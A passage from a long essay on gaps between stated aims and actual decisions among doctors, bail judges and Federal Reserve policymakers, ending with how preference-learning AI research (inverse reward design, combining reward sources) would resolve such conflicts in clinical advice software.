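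The same problem affects a more worrying result, that the rules fitted to 14 of the 81 magistrates used the defendant's gender, although none of the reasons for refusing bail concerns gender. The cases involved more men than women, and the fitting method favoured whichever value of a cue had most often led to conditions or custody, so some of the 14 may have paid no attention to gender.

### A challenge to the simple rule

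According to *On the complexity of traffic judges' decisions* (Leiser and Schatzberg, 2008), the psychologist Arndt Bröder objected that Dhami's comparison was unfair because the simple rule could use whatever number of cues fitted best, while the weighted sum had to use them all. A weighted sum restricted to the provincial court's three questions could match the simple rule exactly by giving each yes one point and predicting conditions or custody for any score above zero.

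Leiser and Schatzberg gave both models the same flexibility and applied them to 639 cases decided by two Israeli traffic judges. The simple rule no longer beat the weighted sum but did about as well, using fewer than two cues on average, compared with at least six. Neither model predicted the sentences well. The simple rule matched roughly 60% of them, when guessing would have matched 50%.

We therefore can't conclude that magistrates go through a short list of questions in their heads. The evidence that they rely heavily on earlier decisions is stronger, because three such decisions predicted 92% of the outcomes in the provincial court, whether added up or considered one at a time.

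One of the traffic judges also sentenced in a way that few judges would state as a policy. This judge gave severe sentences to 89% of Arab defendants who failed to attend, compared with 49% of absent Jewish defendants. Among those who did attend, the figures were 46% and 45%. The 89% represents only about 28 people, and the researchers picked out this combination of ethnicity and attendance after examining the data. In court, the judges talked about educating and deterring drivers and were irritated when defendants stayed away. Both judges declined to discuss how they reached their decisions, so there is no fuller account of their aims to compare with their sentences.

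### New York judges and aims outside the law

New York law gave judges a narrower objective than the Bail Act does. When deciding whether to release a defendant before trial, they were supposed to consider only the risk that the defendant would not return to court. A team of economists and computer scientists studied about 758,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013, and trained an algorithm to predict who would miss a court date.

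Judges released 48.5% of the 1% of defendants with the highest predicted risk, and 56.3% of those released failed to appear. In a simulation, using the algorithm to choose whom to jail reduced missed court dates by 24.7% without jailing more people. Alternatively, it reduced the number jailed by 41.9% without increasing missed court dates.

These figures don't establish that the judges made mistakes, partly because nobody knows whether a jailed defendant would have returned to court. The researchers therefore compared strict and lenient judges who saw similar defendants. Suppose lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants, of whom 15 miss court, and strict judges release 80, of whom 12 miss court. The algorithm starts with the lenient judges' 90 and jails the ten it rates riskiest. If six of those ten had missed court, the algorithm does better than the strict judges at the same release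 rate, because nine of its 80 missed court rather than 12. The calculation uses only defendants who were released, so their behaviour is known.

New York's strict judges were not just applying a lower threshold for jailing people. A judge who is strict because she cares more about missed court dates should jail the riskiest defendants first, but the additional people these judges jailed came from across the whole range of predicted risk.

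The judges might still have had other aims. A judge who jails someone likely to return to court may be worried about violence, even though the law does not allow for that. If an analyst's model leaves out such an aim, a decision that serves it will look like an error. The researchers therefore checked how the algorithm's choices would affect outcomes it had not been trained to predict. If judges were accepting more missed court dates in exchange for less crime, the algorithm's choices should have led to more crime. Instead, every category of crime fell, including violent crime.

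Judges might also have been trying to avoid jailing too many Black and Hispanic defendants. To test this, the researchers required the algorithm to jail the same proportion of each racial group as the judges had. It still reduced missed court dates by nearly 25%. When they required equal release rates for all racial groups, the reduction was 23%. Concern for racial fairness therefore can't explain most of the difference between the judges and the algorithm.

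The tests cover only the aims that the researchers thought of and could measure. A judge may have released a high-risk defendant who would have lost their job in jail or left children without a parent. Such concerns could explain the results only if they applied unusually often to the defendants most likely to miss court. The study also took the judges' objective from the law instead of asking them about it, so it can't show how many would have claimed to be following the law. It does give good evidence that many decisions served neither the legal aim nor its most obvious alternatives.

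### The Federal Reserve's private and public targets

The Federal Open Market Committee sets interest rates for the US Federal Reserve. Economists usually describe its objective with a *loss function*, a formula for how bad a situation is. The loss is smallest when inflation is on target and grows as inflation moves away in either direction. Inferring the target from interest rates requires an accurate model of how the committee thinks the economy works. Rates also reveal little when they are near zero, as they were from 2008 to 2015.

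Shapiro and Wilson (2021), in *Taking the Fed at its Word*, used the committee's language instead. They assumed that policymakers sound more negative when their loss is greater. For each speaker at each meeting, they calculated the share of words on a standard list of negative financial terms and subtracted the share on a list of positive ones. They then related these scores to the inflation forecasts that staff had prepared before the meeting:

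negativity = *δ* × (inflation)² + *θ* × (inflation) + other terms

The target is the inflation rate at which negativity is lowest, −*θ*/(2*δ*). For example, if *δ* were 1 and *θ* were −3, the target would be 1.5%. The other terms account for some people being gloomier than others and, in the fuller versions, for economic growth, unemployment and the stock market.

The main analysis used 1,676 scores from 2000 to 2011. The simplest version gave a target of about 1.25%, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.8% to 1.7%. Another version, in which the loss rises in a straight line on either side of the target instead of a curve, gave 1.55% when it included all the other terms. The committee had no official target until January 2012, when it announced one of 2%, but outsiders widely believed that it had been aiming for 2% all along. The same method gives different answers for different speakers and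 settings:

| Language analysed | Implied inflation target |
|---|---|
| All members in private meetings, 2000–2011 | about 1.5% |
| Members who had privately said they wanted less than 2% | 1.36% |
| Members who had privately said they wanted 2% | 2.25% |
| Governors, who are based in Washington | close to 2% |
| Presidents of the regional reserve banks | about 1.5% |
| Public speeches, 2000–2011 | slightly above 2% |
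| Published minutes, 2000–2011 | about 1.5% |
| Published minutes, 2012–2019 | 2.0% |

This revealed objective comes from private speech rather than action, so it is closer to a second, less guarded statement than to the weights inferred from a doctor's prescriptions. The speech is also not fully private, because the Federal Reserve publishes the transcripts after five years.

Members' explicit statements in the meetings mostly agree with their tone. Shapiro and Wilson found 58 occasions on which a member named a preferred target. Before the financial crisis, 1.5% was the clear favourite. In March 2007, four members wanted 1.5%, three wanted something between 1.5% and 2%, two wanted 1% and only one wanted 2%. By January 2009, seven of the ten who gave a figure wanted 2%. So the main gap was between what policymakers said in private and the impression they gave in public. Some of them knew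 about this gap. In 2006 William Poole, president of the St. Louis reserve bank, told colleagues that Wall Street economists did not believe the committee was aiming for 1% to 2%.

Shapiro and Wilson suggest that policymakers may express less concern about inflation in public than in private. But the published minutes, which summarise each meeting three weeks later without naming speakers, imply the same target as the transcripts. So if the committee was hiding its preference from the public, it did not hide it in the minutes.

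### How far to trust the tone of a meeting

Counting words is a crude way to measure concern. When research assistants rated how negative a sample of the speakers' remarks was, their ratings had a correlation of only 0.40 with the word-based score. Random errors of this kind would make the estimated target less precise without necessarily pushing it up or down. A more serious problem would arise if speakers were gloomy for some other reason when inflation was low, as they might be in a recession. But allowing for the state of the economy made little difference. The straight-line version gave a target of 1.4% both with inflation alone and with economic growth added. Adding all the other terms raised the estimate only to 1.55%. It stayed at around 1.5% in further checks, such as using different word lists and longer forecasts.

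It is also unclear whose target this was, because the estimate averages over everyone at the meeting and only voting members set interest rates. Voting members had an estimated target of 1.75%, compared with 1.51% for non-voting members, so the average may understate the target behind the decisions. However, the difference between the two groups is not statistically significant.

Shapiro and Wilson checked their result against the committee's interest rate decisions. From 2000 to 2008, a standard formula for setting rates fitted those decisions better with a target of 1.5% than with 2%. This is useful support for their result, but it depends on an estimate of the "natural" interest rate, the rate that neither stimulates nor slows the economy. For example, if the committee raises rates by an extra half a point for each point that inflation is above target, an estimate of the natural rate that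 is a quarter of a point too low will make a 2% target look like 1.5%. Shapiro and Wilson used two estimates of the natural rate, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

A more recent analysis of the Federal Reserve's language, *Text Sentiment About Monetary Policy* (Ahn, Cook and colleagues, 2025), puts the target closer to the conventional figure. It finds that the target fell during the 1990s and then settled slightly below 2%. Both studies find that the committee was aiming below 2%, but how far below remains uncertain.

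It is also hard to tell objectives from beliefs in the transcripts. Committee members' negativity depended strongly on economic growth and recent stock market returns, but hardly at all on current unemployment, even though the law requires the Federal Reserve to pursue maximum employment. Members may have cared about growth and share prices for their own sake, or they may have cared about future unemployment and treated falling share prices as a warning of it. Shapiro and Wilson find some evidence that growth mattered in itself, but they don't claim to have settled the question.

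### What differs between the professions

The table compares the three professions in ways that affect how easily an analyst can detect a mismatch.

| | Clinicians | Bail judges | Central bankers |
|---|---|---|---|
| How precise is the official objective? | Guidelines often recommend treatments without giving trade-off weights | New York named one risk; England names several without weights | Often a number for inflation, but rarely one for employment |
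| What can the analyst see when the decision goes the other way? | Untreated patients' later health, but not the results of tests they never had | Nothing about whether jailed defendants would have returned | Nothing, because there is only one economy |
| Who may choose the objective? | Patients, clinicians and the profession all have a say | The legislature | The legislature sets broad goals, and the bank may define them |

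Decisions are easier to test against a precise objective. New York's single legal aim let researchers define a good decision and then add other aims one at a time. The Bail Act does not say how to weigh the seriousness of an offence against a defendant's community ties, so almost any balance between them would comply. The Federal Reserve's objectives were similarly open before 2012. It had no official inflation figure, so a committee member who wanted 1.5% inflation in 2005 was not contradicting one. According to *Central bank mandates and monetary policy stances*, people broadly agree on which objectives the law gives the Federal Reserve but disagree about how it should pursue them.

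Small changes in the wording of a stated aim can also decide whether a pattern counts as a mismatch. Haavio, Heikkinen and colleagues, in *Reading between the lines*, applied a similar analysis of tone to the European Central Bank. Heikkinen's research, summarised in AlphaGalileo's *ECB communication has reflected asymmetric preferences over inflation deviations*, found that under its 1999–2021 strategy the bank was more averse to inflation above its target than below it. For most of that period the bank's stated aim was inflation "below, but close to, 2%", which arguably implies the same asymmetry. Since 2021, as Kilponen and Kontulainen explain in *ECB revised its monetary policy strategy*, the bank has had a 2% target and has regarded misses in either direction as equally undesirable, so the same tone today would conflict with its stated objective.

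Outcomes are easier to study in medicine than in bail decisions or central banking. Researchers can see whether a patient who wasn't given a blood thinner has a stroke, and randomised trials can show how often the drug would have prevented one. Bail researchers have no such trials, but they can compare judges who see similar defendants. Shapiro and Wilson could use neither method, which is one reason to study what central bankers say instead of what they do.

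The professions differ most in what a departure from the stated objective means. A New York judge who jailed someone to prevent crime was pursuing an aim the law had excluded, however reasonable it might seem. When members of the Federal Reserve's committee moved from 1.5% to 2%, they were using discretion the law had left them. A doctor who normally tries hardest to prevent strokes would be right to put avoiding bleeds first for a patient who asks for that, even though the choice would appear in the record as a departure from the doctor's stated priorities.

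## Whether statements or conduct should define the objective

Suppose the mismatch between the invented doctor's words and decisions remains after every check. The doctor says that a serious bleed is as bad as a stroke, but still decides as if the bleed were about twice as bad. Anyone writing down the doctor's objective must then give a bleed either 1 or 2 times the weight of a stroke, or justify using neither. Economists and philosophers have argued over a similar question for decades, mostly about shoppers and savers, and their answers depend on what they think a preference is.

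### Preference as a pattern of choice

On the strictest view, saying that the doctor prefers not to treat patients like A means only that the doctor doesn't treat them, or wouldn't, when treatment is available. In *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, Beck (2024) opposes this view and distinguishes it from two other ideas that share its name: a research programme for building utility functions from choice data, and a rule that economists should use only choices as evidence. An analyst can estimate a revealed weight without accepting either the rule or the strict view.

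The usual objection to defining preferences by choices is that choices also depend on beliefs. In an example that Beck takes from the philosopher Johanna Thoma, Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi after mistaking it for avocado. If we record a preference for wasabi, we will predict Sam's next meal badly. Thoma (*In defence of revealed preference theory*, 2020) accepts the point but thinks it does little damage to the theory, because beliefs can be included in the description of the options. Sam then chose what looked like avocado, and the preference is still nothing more than the choice. According to Beck, Thoma requires such a description to fit what the person believes about the options and to include any perceived feature whose presence or absence would change the choice.

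This works well for the invented doctor who believed the drug was twice as dangerous as it is, because the doctor's decisions fit the stated weight of 1 when judged by that belief. But the analyst has to find out what the doctor expects, and the obvious way is to ask. So even someone who strictly holds that conduct should define the objective may need the doctor's statements to interpret that conduct.

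Beck objects that the second condition lets motives back in. The features that change people's choices are the ones they care about, so an analyst who lists them is using information the theory was supposed to do without. In *Reply to Hausman* (2023), Thoma recommends describing the pattern of choices first and only then asking which mental states explain it. The Plymouth study of GPs followed this order, with decisions first and interviews afterwards. This order is sensible whichever side is right about the nature of preference.

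Critics also object that a choice can't explain itself, so it is uninformative to say that a doctor withheld a drug because the doctor prefers withholding it. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, answers that an explanation need not name a cause. It can instead show that many separate facts fit one pattern, and a single weight that fits hundreds of prescriptions does this.

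These defences concern what "preference" means in economic models. They don't show that a doctor's conduct should determine what the doctor aims for. If a preference is just the pattern in a doctor's decisions, the refusals can't be mistakes by the standard of that preference, because anything the doctor did would be part of the pattern. A doctor who asks "am I doing what I set out to do?" needs some other standard.

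### Preference as a state of mind

In *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973), the economist Amartya Sen argued against equating preference with choice. One of his arguments used the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. People may reach that better outcome by acting as if they had preferences they don't have. Two doctors who both hold back a powerful antibiotic to slow the spread of resistance might be doing this. Each may think their own patient would recover slightly faster with the drug, but from their records it would seem that neither sees any advantage in it.

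In *Rational Fools* (1977), Sen used "commitment" to mean choosing something one expects to be worse for oneself, for instance out of duty. A doctor who stays late with a frightened patient may not prefer to do so in any ordinary sense. We can't tell from the choice how much the doctor acted from inclination and how much from duty.

Hausman (2024), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, holds that a preference is a person's mental ranking of options, based on everything they find relevant to the choice. The ranking leads to a choice only in combination with the person's beliefs and constraints. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, similarly regard preferences as real things that we can't observe directly, like electrons. One of Hausman's arguments is that people have preferences about matters they never get to choose. A voter wants a certain candidate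 to win, but chooses only how to cast one vote. We need to know which candidate the voter wants to win to predict their choice at the next election, when the candidates are different.

Likewise, a doctor ranks outcomes, such as avoiding a stroke, but can choose only between treatments. When a new drug arrives, the doctor's past choices help predict the next one only by showing which outcomes the doctor was pursuing. Hausman's account is therefore the more useful of the two for inferring an objective.

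A doctor's total ranking, as Hausman describes it, isn't an objective that anyone ought to adopt. Because it is total, it includes everything that influences the doctor, from the risk of strokes and bleeds to the fear of a complaint, the fee and the wish to get home on time. Hausman also allows that parts of a ranking may rest on whim and not survive further thought. Even if we knew the ranking perfectly, someone would still have to decide which of its aims belong in medicine.

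### Choices made with full information

A third position is that choices should define the objective only when they match what a person would choose if informed and undistracted. Beshears and colleagues name five conditions under which choices are likely to mislead. Their evidence comes from household finance, and the right-hand column of the table gives situations in which a clinician might meet each condition.

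| Condition | Evidence from finance | Possible case in a clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Passive choice | When workers had to state a choice about joining a pension plan, enrolment fell between the rates under the two defaults | An order form with a dose already filled in |
| Complexity | Each 10 extra funds on the menu went with a 1.5 to 2 point fall in enrolment | A patient with six conditions and nine drugs |
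| Little personal experience | New credit card holders pay five times as much in fees as experienced ones | A disease the doctor sees once in five years |
| Marketing | Funds that track the same share index charge fees that differ by a factor of about ten | A visit from a drug company's salesperson |
| Costs now, benefits later | People agree to a plan in advance and back out when the moment comes | A hard conversation put off until next week |

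When a choice seems doubtful, Beshears and colleagues suggest looking instead at choices people had to make actively, choices by experienced or trained people, and averages over many people. They think none of these methods is perfect, and two only partly carry over to medicine.

Credit card holders learn from experience because they find out quickly that they have made a mistake. Each fee they pay cuts their chance of paying it again the next month by a third. A doctor who withholds a blood thinner may never hear that the patient had a stroke, and a doctor who prescribes it can't see which strokes it prevented, so even thirty years of practice may not change either doctor's habits. Averaging the decisions of many doctors removes errors only if they run in both directions. If most doctors overestimate the danger of a drug, the average of their decisions will contain the same error.

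Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, respect a person's choices for their own sake, without trying to find a true objective behind them, and look for what is consistent in those choices. Roughly, they count option *x* as unambiguously better than *y* if the person never chooses *y* when *x* is available. Where choices conflict, they leave the two options unranked.

Suppose a doctor can give the same kind of patient a blood thinner, aspirin or nothing. The doctor picks the blood thinner in the morning and aspirin late in the evening, and never chooses to give nothing. On this test, both drugs rank above giving nothing, but the test doesn't rank one drug above the other.

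To go further, the analyst has to discard some of the choices, which Bernheim and Rangel allow when the person misunderstood the options. Evidence of the misunderstanding may come from outside the choices. If the computer's log showed that in the evenings the doctor never opened the page with the patient's history of strokes, the analyst would discard the evening choices, and the blood thinner would rank first.

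Bernheim and Rangel think the doctor can't settle the matter by choosing which decisions should stand, because that choice is also made in particular circumstances. A decision made calmly in advance can't show whether calm decisions made in advance are better than decisions made at the bedside. One could ask for a further choice to confirm it, and another to confirm that one, but there would be no natural place to stop.

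Their idea of a mistake is also narrow. Their example is an American visitor to Britain who looks left and steps in front of a car coming from the right. The pedestrian has misjudged the options but has ordinary preferences about being hit. A doctor who sees every fact correctly but gives too little weight to a patient's suffering has made no mistake in this sense, so none of the doctor's decisions would be excluded.

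In *'On the Econ within'* (2016), the economists Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden raise a more basic objection, that work of this kind assumes a rational agent inside each person, whose preferences would appear if we could clear away the errors. The objection applies less to Bernheim and Rangel, who make no claim about underlying objectives. But anyone who asks what a doctor *would* decide if rested and fully informed assumes that there is an answer. The Plymouth GPs rated the same patients so differently after ten months that there may have been no such answer for some of them.

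### Acting for someone else

There is a strong case for deferring to a saver's clear-headed choice of investment, because the savings are the saver's own. That reason doesn't apply to a clinician's choice, however clear-headed, because any stroke or bleed will happen to the patient.

Two patients may have the same risks as patient A but weigh the outcomes differently. For every 100 people like them, the drug prevents 3 strokes and causes 2 serious bleeds. If the first patient considers a bleed half as bad as a stroke, the 2 bleeds count as 1 stroke and the drug is worth taking. If the second considers a bleed twice as bad as a stroke, the bleeds count as 4 strokes and the drug is not worth taking. A doctor who serves both patients well will treat the first and not the second. The only single weight that fits both decisions is 1.5, at which the drug's benefit and harm are equal, but neither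 patient holds that weight and the doctor never used it.

Professional duty can override what the patient wants, as well as what the doctor says or usually does. For example, a doctor may refuse to prescribe an antibiotic to a patient who insists on one for a cold, because it won't help and antibiotic overuse harms other people.

An objective can be open to challenge even when clinicians' statements and decisions agree. Many of the Plymouth GPs said that smoking made them less willing to prescribe a cholesterol drug, and their decisions mostly matched. If their reason is that the drug does smokers less good, trials can show whether that is true. If they hope that refusing it will make people give up cigarettes, a follow-up study could show whether it does. But no study could refute a doctor who thinks smokers deserve less help. Stating that aim openly and acting on it consistently doesn't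 make it acceptable, because it conflicts with the duty to treat people according to their need and their chance of benefit.

Evans and colleagues concluded that doctors need decision aids and clear protocols in this area. A protocol would make doctors treat smokers consistently, but whoever writes it must first decide whether smoking may count against a patient, and why. They couldn't settle this by averaging the GPs' existing policies.

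Doctors who complain that smokers are unwilling to help themselves are also choosing conduct over statements, probably without noticing. They infer what patients want from the fact that they smoke. Yet Beshears and colleagues cite an American survey in which 70% of smokers said they wanted to quit, and 41% had stopped for at least a day in the past year while trying to.

### What conduct has in its favour

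Economists have traditionally preferred behaviour to self-reports because behaviour has consequences for the person, while self-reports have few. This is a good argument for shoppers, who spend their own money, but in medicine the patient bears most of the consequences. A decision can also take up the clinician's time, reduce their income or expose them to a complaint, and avoiding these outcomes can conflict with the patient's interests. Conduct is therefore good evidence of what a clinician will do under pressure, but poorer evidence of what the clinician is trying to achieve.

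Conduct is harder to fake than statements, which matters because there is a large gap between the adherence clinicians claim and the adherence in their records. But Beshears and colleagues point out that people also act to send signals. For example, a doctor may order a scan mainly to make the notes look thorough to a lawyer.

The best argument for using conduct to define the objective is that decisions can reflect skill the clinician can't put into words. An experienced doctor may notice something in how a patient walks and withhold a drug without being able to say why. On this view, a doctor's decisions may be better than the rule the doctor states. The physicians who departed from the stroke score may be an example, because their decisions were better than the score's under one assumption about bleeding.

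But this kind of skill is in predicting who will bleed, which has no bearing on how bad a bleed is compared with a stroke. If the doctor withholds the drug from patients who would in fact bleed more, the decisions serve the stated objective better than the rule does, so the rule needs correcting and the objective can stay as it is. An analyst who responds by raising the weight on bleeds has mistaken the doctor's skill at prediction for a judgment about how bad bleeds are, and the new weight will lead to bad advice about patients who are not frail.

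Conduct can occasionally also be a better guide than statements to what clinicians should aim for. A cancer specialist may say that prolonging life comes first, but seldom recommend more chemotherapy to exhausted patients with a few months left. Shown the pattern, the specialist may say that the stated aim was wrong, and that time at home without nausea had mattered all along. A colleague with the same record might notice that most of the patients were over 80, and be ashamed of having given up on them early. We can tell the two cases apart only by whether the specialist can offer a reason that the patients themselves could accept, so the argument for trusting conduct over statements still depends on a stated reason.

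### What statements have in their favour

People can question a stated aim. We can ask a doctor why smoking should count against a patient and judge the answer, but a regression weight comes with no reasons to judge. Patients can refuse a treatment whose aim they don't share, if someone has told them what it is. A hospital can hold a doctor to a stated policy. And a doctor who learns that half of their prescriptions followed a box already ticked on the form can say that this isn't their aim and change how they prescribe.

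Beshears and colleagues think self-reports should carry some weight, for a similar reason: it would be odd to work out what is good for people without considering their own views. They also suggest that self-reported confidence could help identify unreliable choices, because in an experiment with index funds, people who chose low-fee funds were more confident in their choice than people who chose expensive ones. An analyst could ask clinicians to rate their confidence in each decision as they make it, and see whether the mismatch between stated aims and decisions shrinks when the low-confidence decisions are left out. This would miss any error that a clinician makes with confidence, and an exaggerated fear of bleeding could easily be one.

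Statements can still be careless or self-serving, as earlier sections showed. A statement deserves more authority if the doctor still stands by it after seeing the arithmetic and their own record and hearing from people who have had a stroke or a bleed. The resulting weight may be neither 1 nor 2.

### Standards that belong to the role

A similar argument has arisen in AI research. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) criticise the common assumption that an AI system should satisfy people's preferences, as inferred from their choices or ratings. They argue that people construct their preferences from values and norms, and that those preferences change over time, differ between contexts and are sometimes unacceptable. They propose that a system should instead meet standards appropriate to its social role, which everyone with a stake in them should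 help to negotiate.

Part of their case concerns how companies already train chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and the model learns to produce the kind they rate higher. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that the raters are usually judging whether an answer is helpful, harmless or true, not saying what they would like for themselves. Their ratings are therefore evidence about a standard, although developers often describe the training as matching human preferences.

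We can read a clinician's record in the same way. A prescription is a judgement that this treatment is good for this patient, and gives little evidence of the doctor's own tastes. On this reading, the doctor's statements and decisions are both fallible evidence about good prescribing, and neither defines it. This explains why the policy on smokers is open to criticism even though the doctors' words and decisions agreed. It also fits the case of the two patients with identical risks, whom a good prescriber is supposed to treat differently.

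The approach also changes whose views count. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine asking users whether they would enjoy a system that writes copyrighted stories. Most say yes, but a simple vote count would overlook the stories' owners, who might reasonably have a veto. When the issue is harm, they suggest giving extra weight to the people most exposed to it, partly because those people tend to know more about it. For the blood thinner, this would mean hearing from patients who have had strokes and bleeds before averaging doctors' views.

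*Positive Alignment* (2026) accepts that the standards of a role may sometimes override preferences. *Position* (2026) argues for a minimum standard that no system may fall below, and admits that this rules out a great many preferences people actually have. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) raises the practical worry that a model trained on recorded preferences stays fixed to those people held when the data were collected. Prescribing records from 2005, for example, reflect what doctors thought reasonable when warfarin was nearly the only choice.

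A profession can have bad standards, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that many social norms are oppressive. They leave society to decide what the standards should be, but a society that disagrees about medicine will disagree about these too. We can also learn what a role requires only from what people say and do, so we still have the same conflicting evidence, although we now use it to infer the role's requirements rather than clinicians' aims.

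Standards are also vague about numbers. The duty to act in the patient's interest rules out punishing smokers or protecting the doctor's free time, but it doesn't specify how many strokes are as bad as one bleed. A patient who understands the risks can supply that figure. If a patient arrives unconscious and alone, the doctor has to guess it. The stated figure of 1 and the revealed figure of 2 are then two guesses about what the patient would want, and a survey of similar patients could show which is closer.

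## What a learning system should do when the two disagree

Suppose a hospital wants software that advises on blood thinners and learns partly from the invented doctor, whose stated weight is 1 and revealed weight is 2. The software needs a policy for the next patient even if nobody has settled which weight should count as the doctor's objective. The table shows five possible policies for patients like A (3 strokes prevented and 2 bleeds caused per 100) and patients like B (5 strokes prevented and 2 bleeds caused per 100).

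| Policy | Patients like A | Patients like B | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the statement | Recommend the drug | Recommend the drug | The statement may be a careless round number |
| Follow the conduct | Advise against the drug | Recommend the drug | The software copies errors, habits and shortages |
| Treat both as evidence | Depends on how reliable each one is | Recommend the drug | Wrong assumptions produce confident mistakes |
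| Act only where they agree | Give no advice | Recommend the drug | Doctors get no help with the hardest cases |
| Ask | Question the doctor first | Recommend the drug | Questions take time, and the answers may be wrong |

The policies differ only for patients whose balance of benefit and harm lies between the two weights, so a hospital should first count how many such patients it has. Abaluck and colleagues originally estimated that about 1.7 strokes are prevented per bleed for veterans at the 10th percentile of benefit and 3.3 for those at the 90th. If so, policies using weights of 1 and 2 would probably differ for only a minority of patients, and it might be feasible to ask about each one.

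### Treating statements and decisions as evidence

AI researchers developed the evidence view partly because people often give machines badly specified goals. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) treats the objective that a designer writes down as a clue to what the designer wants. It assumes that designers tend to write objectives that work well in the settings they have in mind. In symbols,

P(written objective | true objective) ∝ exp(*R*)

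where *R* is how well the resulting behaviour serves the true objective in those settings. A machine that reasons this way can be cautious in new settings, where the written objective is a poorer guide. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) builds on the same method.

If the doctor was thinking of patients like B, an answer of "1" is little evidence that the weight is 1 rather than 2, because both weights lead to prescribing. The answer is more informative if the doctor was thinking of patients like A.

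Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, apply the evidence view to many other kinds of behaviour, including demonstrating a task, comparing two options, pushing a robot away and switching it off. They interpret each as a choice a person makes, often implicitly, in pursuit of an objective. We can likewise treat what a doctor says and what the doctor prescribes as evidence about a single unknown objective.

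### Five refusals and one statement

Suppose that three explanations of the doctor's behaviour are equally likely before we have any evidence:

- **Weight 1:** The doctor gives a bleed the same weight as a stroke, and the patients are as the records describe.
- **Weight 2:** The doctor gives a bleed twice the weight of a stroke, and the patients are as the records describe.
- **Hidden frailty:** The doctor gives a bleed the same weight as a stroke, but the patients are frailer than the records show. The drug would cause 4 bleeds per 100 of them instead of 2.

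The doctor says "1". We assume the chance of this answer is 0.8 if the true weight is 1 and 0.4 if it is 2. The doctor then withholds the drug from five patients whose records look like patient A's.

Prescribing is worth 3 − 2 = 1 under weight 1, and 3 − 4 = −1 under weight 2 or hidden frailty. The logit formula from the choice experiments then gives a 27% chance of withholding the drug from each patient in the first case, and a 73% chance in the other two.

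| Explanation | Chance of saying "1" | Chance of five refusals | Product | Probability after the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight 1 | 0.8 | 0.0014 | 0.0011 | 0.4% |
| Weight 2 | 0.4 | 0.209 | 0.084 | 33% |
| Hidden frailty | 0.8 | 0.209 | 0.167 | 66% |

The last column divides each product by the sum of all three. The refusals almost rule out the explanation that takes both the statement and the records at face value. But the stated weight still has about a 67% chance of being right, because the hidden frailty explanation also includes it.

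More refusals can't distinguish a weight of 2 from hidden frailty, because a refusal has a 73% chance under either explanation. Hidden frailty would still be twice as likely after 500 refusals. That ratio comes entirely from the assumed chances that the doctor would say "1", which are 0.8 under hidden frailty and 0.4 under a weight of 2. If those chances were equal, the two explanations would be equally probable.

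The software could instead ask whether these patients were frailer than their records show. Suppose the doctor says yes 90% of the time if they were frailer and 10% if they weren't. A yes raises the probability of hidden frailty to 95%, and a no raises the probability of weight 2 to 81%.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves a general version of this result. If two data sources leave different things uncertain, combining them leaves less uncertainty than using either alone. But the paper notes that most sources seem to leave similar things uncertain unless they cover more than one environment. Records from a clinic that measures frailty might therefore help as much as the question would.

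We can also estimate what the question is worth. Suppose the next patients have the same risks as patient A and are definitely not frail. Before asking, the average of the possible weights is 1.33, so prescribing does as much good as preventing 3 − 2 × 1.33, or about 0.34, strokes per 100 patients, and the software should recommend the drug. A yes wouldn't change that. A no, which has a 37% chance, would raise the average weight to 1.81 and make the drug not worth giving. Averaged over both answers, being able to change the advice is worth about 0.23 prevented strokes per 100 patients. If the answer applied to 1,000 patients, asking the question would do as much good as preventing about two strokes.

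If the patient has a considered view of strokes and bleeds, the software should use the patient's weight instead of the doctor's.

### When the assumptions are wrong

If nobody had thought of frailty, the list would have contained only weight 1 and weight 2, and the same evidence would have given weight 2 a probability of 99%. If the patients really were frail, that answer would be wrong, and further refusals would raise its probability.

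The calculation also treats the five refusals as separate pieces of evidence. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) similarly assumes that the objectives a designer writes for different settings are independent of each other given the true objective, and calls this a reasonable simplification. It may not be reasonable for a doctor, since all five refusals could come from one habit or from the same default on an order form. If we count them as a single refusal, the probability of weight 1 rises from 0.4% to 20%. The statement and the refusals may not be independent either, because a doctor who remembers the refusals may choose an answer that fits them.

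Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, studied what to do when two sources conflict because at least one is misleading. In their example, Alice says she wants avocado toast but almost always eats cake. She may have said "toast" to impress her friends, or she may want to eat better but give in to temptation. If the software's models of what she says and does leave out these possibilities, every candidate objective will seem very unlikely. Rescaling these tiny probabilities to add up to 100% can then produce nonsense.

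They recommend considering a wider range of objectives, including compromises between the two sources. Suppose Alice asks for the shortest flight but has usually bought the cheapest. Her options are $1 for 9 hours, $2 for 5 hours, $6 for 2 hours and $9 for 1 hour. If she values an hour as much as a dollar, the $2 flight is best, although neither her request nor her past purchases would lead the software to choose it. For the invented doctor, the software should likewise consider a weight of 1.5 as well as 1 and 2.

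The method simulates someone who sometimes follows one objective and sometimes the other, then uses inverse reinforcement learning to find a single objective that would produce the same mixture of behaviour. Judged by the true objective, acting on the result provably does no worse than acting on the worse of the two original objectives. This guarantee is limited because both the doctor's statement and the doctor's record could be badly wrong.

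The researchers tested the method in a simulated kitchen, where a robot can make pasta directly from flour, or turn the flour into dough and then into cake or toast. If one source favours cake and the other toast, the robot should make dough and wait for more information. But if both sources might also be wrong about pasta, it should leave the flour alone. The more the robot relies on what the sources agree about, the less protection it has against an error they share. Acting only where clinicians' statements and conduct agree has the same weakness, as with the GPs who were openly reluctant to treat smokers.

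Taking a bleeding history would be a clinical equivalent of making dough, because it is useful whichever weight is right. But waiting is riskier in a clinic. The kitchen robot measures lost options against doing nothing, and flour keeps while the robot waits. A patient who goes without a blood thinner while the software waits may have a stroke, so software for clinics would need to count the harm of delay as well as the harm of acting too soon.

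Krasheninnikov and colleagues assume that the robot can get more information later, but they did not test how well their method helps it choose questions. They also knew exactly what each action in the kitchen would do, which an analyst of medical records does not know.

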